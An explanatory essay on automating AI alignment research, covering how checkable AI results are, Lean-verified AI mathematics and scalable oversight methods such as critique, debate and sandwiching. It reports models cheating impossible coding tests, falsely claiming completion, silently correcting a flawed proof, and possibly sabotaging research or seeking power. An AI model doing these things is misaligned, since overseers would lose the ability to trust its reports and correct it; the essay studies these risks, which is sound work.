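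During those 18 months, an overseer might receive a codebase too large to follow, written for an experiment that a doctoral student would have known to reject. The overseer needs help with the code but should overrule the system on the experiment. Once the system reaches Carlsmith's milestone, all its research abilities are at least at expert level, so the overseer no longer has to catch such poor experiments, but the code becomes even harder to follow. Developers also have to train the system to reach that milestone while some of its work is too hard to follow and some is still below expert level.

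### Keeping the judgement calls for people

People might avoid much of this by handing over the engineering and keeping the judgement calls for themselves. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code, runs standard experiments mostly on its own, and does most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model did. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it has also passed the brainstorming interview his team uses to assess researchers. Decisions that depend on research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, take up only a very small fraction of the team's time. Even if models never acquired taste, automating the rest would let people do far more research. If those decisions took 5% of the time, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law would be 20 times.

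Leike's optimism also comes from automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another AI judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits during 2025, and Leike found that simple changes to the training data were very effective. He calls the audits very imperfect and says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. Aligning superintelligence remains unsolved, but Leike thinks that instead of doing it directly, people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* stresses Leike's warning that a solvable problem still has to be solved. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential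 risk from misalignment to 7%.

A footnote to Leike's post gives a much lower estimate of the tools' value. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A team that loses a quarter of its people breaks even if the rest become a third more productive, so the managers valued the tools at roughly 11–33% more output per person. Leike's team had automated most of its coding by then or soon after. Amdahl's law predicts a small gain like this if coding was never most of the job, but an informal poll about an unpopular trade is weak evidence.

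A commenter beneath *Alignment is not solved* objected that nobody can separate the judgement calls from the technical work. The commenter argued that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of these calls, such as how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns in the data to mention. Overseers can't realistically check them all, and copies of the same model may all make the same mistakes. Leike replied that most of these calls probably don't matter much, and that people will still evaluate the important results for some time. He agreed that fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria, are one of the plan's biggest weak points. His team had worked on them for much of 2025 and made little progress.

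In the invented project on false answers, a small decision spoiled the result. The researcher kept the obvious judgement call, which was whether the problem deserved a few days' work, but the system decided to pair every question the chat model got wrong with "I don't know", which looks like a detail of building a dataset. By contrast, the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up early on building a detector, an error that anyone reading a daily summary could have corrected in a sentence. Leaving the judgement calls to the researcher works well for errors like the agent's, which come up at a decision that somebody reviews, but does little about errors inside work that everyone regards as technical.

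The division of labour may also become hard to maintain. The same commenter expects a model that does many papers' worth of research in a week to develop a sense of what works that it can't put into words, much as senior scientists do. Its overseers would then have to follow its judgment without understanding it or give up much of the speed. Leike expects people to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because alignment research is their own field. That is plausible for its choice of experiments, but even people who know the field can't read a month's worth of code in an afternoon.

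### Whether a useful researcher is already dangerous

Filan raised a different worry with Leike. A useful AI alignment researcher would have to be clever and creative, plan towards a goal, and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, and that combination sounds dangerous in itself. Filan also asked what would be left for such a system to solve if developers already knew how to make it safe.

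Leike answered the last question by saying that systems far smarter than people will need quite different techniques. The automated researcher would begin by aligning its own next version, which would align the one after that. He described this to Wiblin as aligning "GPT-N+1", which is much easier than aligning a superintelligence in one step. At every step, though, people must be confident enough in the new model to use its research. An AI-written alignment paper might contain flaws that they miss, or steer them towards techniques that give the AI more power.

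Leike considered it an empirical question whether research skills or dangerous skills arrive first. Developers can test how well a model can lie consistently, or how well it could copy its own weights (the numbers that define it) to an outside computer, and compare this with how much it helps with research. If research skills arrive a year before the dangerous ones, the uneven profile gives developers a year of fairly safe help. But the premises are just as compatible with the opposite order, in which a system becomes excellent at breaking into computers while it is still bad at choosing experiments.

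Leike also suggested giving the system only small, self-contained tasks, such as proposing the next experiments after a paper, so that it would never need long-term goals. Filan saw a conflict with automating 99.9% of the work, because deciding what to do next requires having the whole plan in mind. Leike proposed putting the plan in the prompt and having people reward each suggestion if it looked like a good direction, rather than waiting years to find out whether it was. This might produce a less capable researcher, but if OpenAI used it internally, it wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. Practice has since moved away from small tasks, and OpenAI's "research intern" takes on work that would occupy a person for days.

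Rewarding suggestions that look good to people can go wrong in the same way as rewarding write-up A. One critic, in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, called this the main problem with outsourcing alignment research.

Carlsmith expects any AI capable of causing a loss of human control to also be capable of expert-level alignment research, so someone will probably have an AI that can do this research for at least a while before control is lost. This expectation is harder to defend if an AI's abilities are uneven, because taking control might need a narrower set of skills than good research does. It also concerns only what the AI is able to do, and Carlsmith warns that an AI seeking power could sabotage its research or hold back its best work.

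### Whether there is a safe and useful stage

Even if useful systems come before dangerous ones, the interval may be too short. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He thinks it is unclear whether people will get to benefit from this stage, especially for long. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* had already identified much the same crux in Leike's plan, which is that somebody might build a system only a conceptual advance could make safe, and do so before the automated alignment researcher had done significant work.

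The amount of research done during the stage is its length multiplied by the speed-up. Six months at twice the normal speed yields a year's worth of research, while six months at 100 times the normal speed yields 50 years' worth. But speed-ups as large as 100 times come only near full automation, when the AI systems' strongest abilities are furthest above the human level and people can check the smallest share of the work.

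Leike gave Filan two reasons for hope. Training a large new model takes months, so even an AI that could help build its successor would be available for alignment work in the meantime. And because far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, the same amount of automated labour would help alignment more. The second reason assumes that both fields would get the same amount of this labour. The small share of Anthropic's research computing power that goes to safety work suggests they may not.

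AI systems can also help with research long before they can do all of it. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists tasks that companies could automate now, such as looking for suspicious logic in code, spotting anomalies in data and raising the alarm when an experiment goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can collect plenty of training data for them. The overall speed-up is modest because the tasks that aren't automated still take as long as before (Amdahl's law), but some of the automated tasks are checks, so automating them also reduces the work of oversight.

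Carlsmith argues that the alternatives are no more promising. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP. That doesn't mean either is possible, but even if neither is, automated research could still produce the evidence needed to persuade people not to build superintelligence.

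People can stay involved after AI reaches this milestone. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before hand-off, the AI could continue its research while people evaluated the results as they came out and intervened only when they found a problem. This would avoid most of the delay described by Amdahl's law, but it would protect only against problems that people can find.

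## Which research results people can check

Whether people find a problem in a piece of research depends on how hard the work is to check, which can differ from how hard it was to produce. A system might write a proof that no mathematician could have written, and a program might verify it in half an hour. The same system might propose a research plan that any experienced scientist could improve, and nobody would know for years whether the plan was good.

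### Producing a result and checking it

| | People can check it cheaply | Checking is slow or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The system produces it better than people | A proof in code that a program can verify | A thousand-page proof in prose |
| The system produces it worse than people | A results table that doesn't match the experiment's records | A choice of research direction for the next year |

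Overseers can check a proof written in code however far it exceeds human ability. They don't have to follow the argument or trust the system that wrote it, because a proof-checking program rejects any proof with a gap. If the system submits 999 broken proofs and one valid one, rejecting the broken ones takes only some computing time. A thousand-page proof in prose may be just as brilliant, but an expert has to read it, and experts miss errors in much shorter papers.

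A results table that doesn't match the experiment records does little harm, because a short script can find the mismatch and send the work back. If an AI system is bad at choosing research directions, letting it choose is much riskier, because a poor choice can look reasonable for a year. People should choose the direction themselves, even though their choices take just as long to check.

Work moves from the bottom row of the table to the top as systems become more capable, but it moves from the right column to the left only when checks improve. Debate and critique, in which AI systems look for faults in each other's work, are attempts to build better checks for results that no program can verify.

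### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a paper's findings imply.

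Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people tend to make the same mistake when judging the result.

Adding more reviewers doesn't correct systematic mistakes. In the invented project on false answers, reviewers with ten minutes each preferred the worse write-up seven times out of ten. A majority of 11 such reviewers, judging independently, would prefer it about 92% of the time. More time would probably correct this error, because the arithmetic is simple, but on a hard-to-supervise task even experts with plenty of time make mistakes.

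Whole fields have gone wrong in this way. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science progresses despite such errors because researchers keep testing and revising their ideas, but that this works less well in fields where tests are less decisive, such as psychology.

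A crisp task can also include fuzzy ones. In automated red teaming, an AI system searches for ways to make another model misbehave. This looks crisp because the model either misbehaves or doesn't. But the system also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what happened, and its overseers may see only the final count.

### Three kinds of alignment research

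Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research divides the work into three kinds, according to how people can evaluate it. One kind aims to raise a number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. An overseer can check this work by measuring the number again on cases the system never saw, and by asking whether the number still reflects what people care about. The Claude agents that trained a strong model with a weaker one's guidance did this kind of work.

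In normal science, researchers propose an explanation and test it by experiment. A team that wanted to know why the chat model gave fewer false answers would be doing normal science. Its overseers would read the experiment's design, repeat the experiment, and run new ones that could distinguish the proposed explanation from competing ones.

Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, is research that experiments and formal proofs do little to check. One example is an argument about whether an AI system that behaves well while people can switch it off would still behave well once they can't. An overseer can only judge how convincing the argument is. Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be checked, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because mathematics and experiments could test it.

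One critic of the essay objected that normal science needs conceptual thinking too. The critic had found that one measurement of how long cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, gave about 1 millisecond, while others gave about 10. The shorter time is probably how long the chemical takes to clear from the gap between the cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption. Both results might repeat perfectly. Repeating an experiment won't expose this kind of error, because the researchers are mistaken about what they are measuring.

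Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests the explanation, further experiments can test it. Biology and physics need the same kind of thinking, so companies have commercial reasons to build AI systems that are good at it. He is more worried about alignment research that resembles philosophy or futurism, where people have a worse record of telling good work from bad. His reply is persuasive if somebody suggests the explanation, but an overseer reading a single well-executed study may have no reason to suspect that another one is needed.

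### Claims that are unsafe to test

Some alignment claims have a decisive test, but running it could be catastrophic. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher on AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients.

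Feedback in capabilities research is often fairly direct and fairly safe. A company that wants an AI system to make money can have it trade first with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and then have it try to raise the value of a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback than the last and is riskier, but a careless company could survive several failures and learn from them. Even something as fuzzy as the quality of a research idea eventually affects benchmark scores.

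Alignment research may have no such sequence of steps. The direct way to find out whether a superintelligence is safe is to deploy it, and if it is unsafe, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. The safe alternatives are to test weaker models or to ask people who read the research whether it looks good. Training a system to satisfy those readers would again reward write-up A.

The note treats the existence of fairly safe, fairly direct feedback as a crux for automated alignment research. Whether such feedback exists depends partly on how much today's experiments reveal about superhuman systems, and partly on whether models improve gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can reasonably use evidence about one to predict how the next will behave. If capability jumps, they can't test the most important prediction in advance. Alignment research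 could then fall fatally behind capabilities research, even if the alignment problem has a solution.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Leike's 2022 plan relies on research being easier to check than to produce, as is the case for much other work. A reviewer spends hours on a paper that took months to write. One multiplication, 83 × 97, shows that 8,051 isn't prime, while finding a factor by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions.

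But picking the best of a million machine-generated ideas, as Leike imagined, also requires accurate checking, even if checking is far easier than producing ideas. The rarer good ideas are, the more accurate the checking must be. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and a reviewer recognises every good idea but also approves 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million ideas, the reviewer approves 100 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones, so 99% of the approved ideas are bad.

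Training on human approval makes the reviewer's job even harder because, as with write-up A, it favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a system may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The critic who used the neurotransmitter example made a deeper objection to Leike's assumption. If an AI reviewer names something missing from a paper, a person can usually confirm the omission, but the person has nothing specific to check if the AI reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that capabilities research has much the same difficulty, because nobody can be sure that a system has suggested the best new model design it could have found. That is true, but missing a flaw in a safety argument is more serious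 than missing a better design, because the company may deploy a dangerous model rather than just lose some efficiency.

Each side is right about a different kind of claim. Leike's view holds for claims that one example can establish, such as that a certain prompt makes a model lie, because anyone can run the prompt. The critic's view holds for claims that something doesn't exist, such as that no prompt makes the model lie. Kirgis and colleagues' detector agent made this second kind of claim when it argued that no working detector could exist. Its reviewer easily saw that the argument was weak, but no experiment could have confirmed the conclusion. If the agent had built a working detector, the reviewer could have tried it on new data.

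Testing can support such claims but can't prove them. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000 in similar situations. It could still fail about 3,000 times over 10 million similar requests. The tests also provide little evidence about different situations, including those in which the model has more power than it had during testing.

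### What a Lean proof certifies

A mathematical proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases, even though it has a finite number of steps to check. The Riemann hypothesis is such a claim about the Riemann zeta function, which takes in a number and returns another. According to the hypothesis, every input for which the function returns zero lies on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from a known set of "trivial" exceptions. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians had used computers to confirm this for trillions of inputs, which left infinitely many unchecked.

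On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had produced with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof contains a formal statement of the theorem and the reasoning that leads to it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

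The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid according to several separate checkers.

Machines did most of this work, but the first item depended on experts, who had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Without a vetted statement, a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it says something else. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the code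 matches the claim.

In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, is well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. The physicists did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page prose proof, which was still unpublished when they announced their approval on November 10.

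The checking software can have faults too. Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean. The verifiers of the Riemann proof therefore used checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. For a mistake to go unnoticed now, several unrelated programs would have to fail on the same 17 million lines.

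### When the code and the paper differ

A Lean proof certifies the theorem but not the paper published with it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an internal system had solved the problem. The system's proof shows that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, where they break down, within a finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said it took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI released the Lean code and a 166-page paper.

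In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code doesn't follow the paper's argument. One step bounds the size of a function and its first $m$ derivatives. The paper claims to do this using $m+4$ derivatives of another function, but the Lean code uses $m+5$ and so proves a weaker bound, though the formal proof still reaches the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

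Bastounis and colleagues also give a much simpler example, the true statement that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \geq -1.$$

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised a polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because the polynomial equals 1 at $x=0$ and this product equals −1. The model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the error, and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

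They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible mathematical texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with its code. But the comparison takes expert time, which formal verification was meant to save. A team can skip it if they need only the theorem, but not if they want to reuse a step from the paper.

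### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. People can take months or years to review a major result.

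A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. The true share with errors is probably higher, because outside experts had barely begun to read them.

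None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena, but Lean had not necessarily confirmed their main results. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed it did.

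By late November, more than half of the main results still lacked a formal proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The unformalised papers still await review, and readers can't tell from their appearance which ones are sound.

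Newer results have been checked to different degrees. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes two proofs, published on November 23, of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. Three independent checkers had accepted Anthropic's version, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Nobody outside their team had checked it yet, and part of the numerical evidence it relies on was unpublished.

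People also want more from a result than correctness. Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and found seven that seemed relevant. Some results may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Lean can't detect either shortcoming, because it accepts any correct proof, even if the theorem is trivial or 50 years old.

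A correct and important proof can still leave people without the understanding they wanted. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that other sciences have nothing comparable to Lean. If an AI system gave an unexplained answer in medicine, or in most alignment research, people would also have no formal check that it was correct.

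### When the system can tamper with the check

People can also check computer code easily by writing tests and running them. But it may be easier for a system to get around the tests than to do the task. The verifiers of the Riemann proof guarded against this by exporting the proof to a file of inert data, so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere with the checkers. A coding agent often works on the same computer as its tests and may be able to edit them.

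Bowkis and colleagues cite two measurements from system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Both come from coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviors, so they don't show which model is more honest. Ordinary tasks give a model less reason to do either, and newer models may behave differently.

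False reports are easy to count when tasks are known to be impossible, because every claim of success is false. Researchers can rarely count them this way, since they often don't know whether a solution exists. Suppose a system completes 90% of the possible tasks it receives, admits failure on the rest, and falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. If a tenth of its tasks are impossible, about 3% of its claimed successes are false. If half are impossible, as they might be on a difficult research problem, the figure is 24%. The same system's claims can therefore be much less reliable on the problems where people most need its help.

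## Scalable oversight: judging work with AI help

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues add in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that the supervision must stay reliable after models reach roughly human-level ability. People can't fully trust the AI helpers either, so each method needs a way for a person to catch the helper's mistakes. Each method also makes its own assumptions about what people and AI systems are good at.

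### AI critique and recursive reward modelling

In AI critique, one model lists the faults in another model's work, and a person reads the list before judging the work. A critic reading write-up A from the invented project might point out that the chat model attempts only 63 questions, down from 90. A reviewer who liked the 40% headline can confirm this from the results table in seconds. Critique helps when the critic finds faults the reviewer would miss and the reviewer can recognise a real fault once it is pointed out. A critic that misses the same faults as the reviewer adds little, and one that is more persuasive than accurate can make the reviewer's judgment worse.

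People also have to train the critic. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which treats training the critic as an easier version of the original problem. People first train helpers on narrow tasks that they can judge without AI help, such as comparing a results table with the experiment's records. They then use those helpers to judge and reward a more capable system, which helps them judge the next one.

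The method assumes that a helper's work is always easier to judge than the work it helps with. This is plausible when the helper checks a table, but doubtful when it assesses which experiments matter, because judging that assessment takes nearly as much research taste as judging the project.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can handle harder subquestions.

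Here the person has to be good at splitting questions and combining answers, and the model has to be reliable on the pieces. Small errors add up quickly. If the person splits a question into three parts, and the model keeps splitting each part into three until there have been five rounds of splitting in all, the result is $3^5 = 243$ small questions. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 243 right only about 9% of the time. A good decomposition needs some redundancy, so that one wrong answer doesn't spoil the result.

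### Debate

In debate, the person has to settle only one of those small questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, possibly in the same way. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate each time.

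The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below $2^{30}$, which is about 1.07 billion. She also states how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. If her total is false but the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether the last number is prime.

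In the simplest version Alice makes one statement $x$, Bob makes one reply $y$, and the judge $H$ returns 1 if Alice wins the debate about question $q$. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that she has a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating moves. A judge with limited computing time who checks answers unaided can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't algorithms. Their one experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. When debaters chose which six pixels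 of a handwritten digit to reveal to it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Debating whether a model became more honest

Suppose Alice and Bob, two copies of a capable model, debate whether the training in the invented project made the chat model more honest. Both accept that an honest model answers when it knows the answer and says "I don't know" when it doesn't. The judge can't follow the training script.

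Alice says the model did become more honest. It declines 27 more questions than before, and we can suppose that the original model had answered 12 of these falsely and 15 correctly. Bob attacks the 15, because a model that withholds answers it knows hasn't become more honest. Alice replies that 13 of the 15 were lucky guesses. They agree that the original model knew an answer if it gets the question right at least nine times out of ten. Alice labels each of the 15 questions "known" or "guessed", and Bob challenges her label for question 41. The disputed claim has narrowed as follows:

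1. The training made the chat model more honest.
2. Nearly all the new refusals are on questions the original model couldn't reliably answer.
3. Of the 15 questions it had answered correctly, 13 were lucky guesses.
4. Question 41 was a lucky guess.

The judge asks the original model question 41 ten times and compares its answers with the answer key. If nine or more are right, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins. The judge doesn't need to know anything about machine learning to do this.

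The judge never checks the other 14 labels, and relies on Bob to have found a false one if there was any. This is why the debaters must be evenly matched. If Bob can't tell which labels are false, he may challenge a true one, and Alice wins with a false summary. Training a model against a copy of itself makes the debaters equal in general ability, but the two sides of a question may call for different skills. A model that writes persuasively but reads experiment records badly is better at defending a false summary than at exposing one, so the false side could win a debate between two copies of it.

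Bob's victory would also show only that Alice overstated her evidence. With one false label out of 15, the training may still have worked. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. In a variant that Anthropic (2023) described, the judge weighs the whole transcript and doesn't have to focus on one decisive point. This makes the process less brittle but makes some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve.

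### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate also fails if Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob has to challenge a step, and if he picks at random he is right 1% of the time. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument, including a sound one. Alice can produce such an argument with little computing power, while finding the flaw may take more than either debater has.

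Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, a prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim whose estimate it considers wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of Alice's 100 steps a 99% probability of being correct, which amounts to expecting one mistake. If the prover can't locate the mistake either, it can't show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

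The guarantee assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, isn't stable, because the conclusion is 37% likely if each step is 99% likely, but 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely. The guarantee therefore suits arguments supported by several lines of evidence better than long chains of deduction. It also assumes that both systems play close to their best and that training reflects the rewards accurately. When researchers trained language models on the protocol with reinforcement learning, these assumptions did not hold.

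### Sandwiching: tests with the experts held back

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching experiments to test whether people can use AI help well. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts score those answers only at the end.

Such tests are possible because models' abilities are uneven. On some tasks, a model is better than non-experts but worse than the best experts, so it can help the non-experts while the experts can still check the answers. Researchers can use these tasks to rehearse overseeing a superhuman system.

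Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using answer keys instead of the experts. Participants could chat freely with an Anthropic model. One group answered 100 four-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another had five minutes each to answer 100 four-choice questions from QuALITY, each on a story of about 5,000 words.

| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
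|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the reason may not apply to more capable systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on MMLU, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

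A rough calculation supports them. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-choice questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they kept the answers they knew and used the model's answers, which are right 57.2% of the time, for the other questions, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, nearly five points below the actual score. On that task, people could check the model by asking it for a quotation and looking it up in the story. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does as well on the remaining questions as on the rest, which is probably generous.

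Deferring to the model stops helping once the model has all the knowledge the person has. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 192 people questions chosen to be hard without specialist knowledge, covering law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-choice questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's own answers.

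Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both choices. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. They did do better on the questions the model had got wrong, the cases an overseer most needs to catch, but this result came from an exploratory analysis. A later study in the same paper raises the question of how AI assistance changes people's ability to catch errors.

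### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

Early debate experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models debated questions about QuALITY stories while the judge, another model, saw only the passages they chose to quote. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, debate was the only method under which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters became more skilled.

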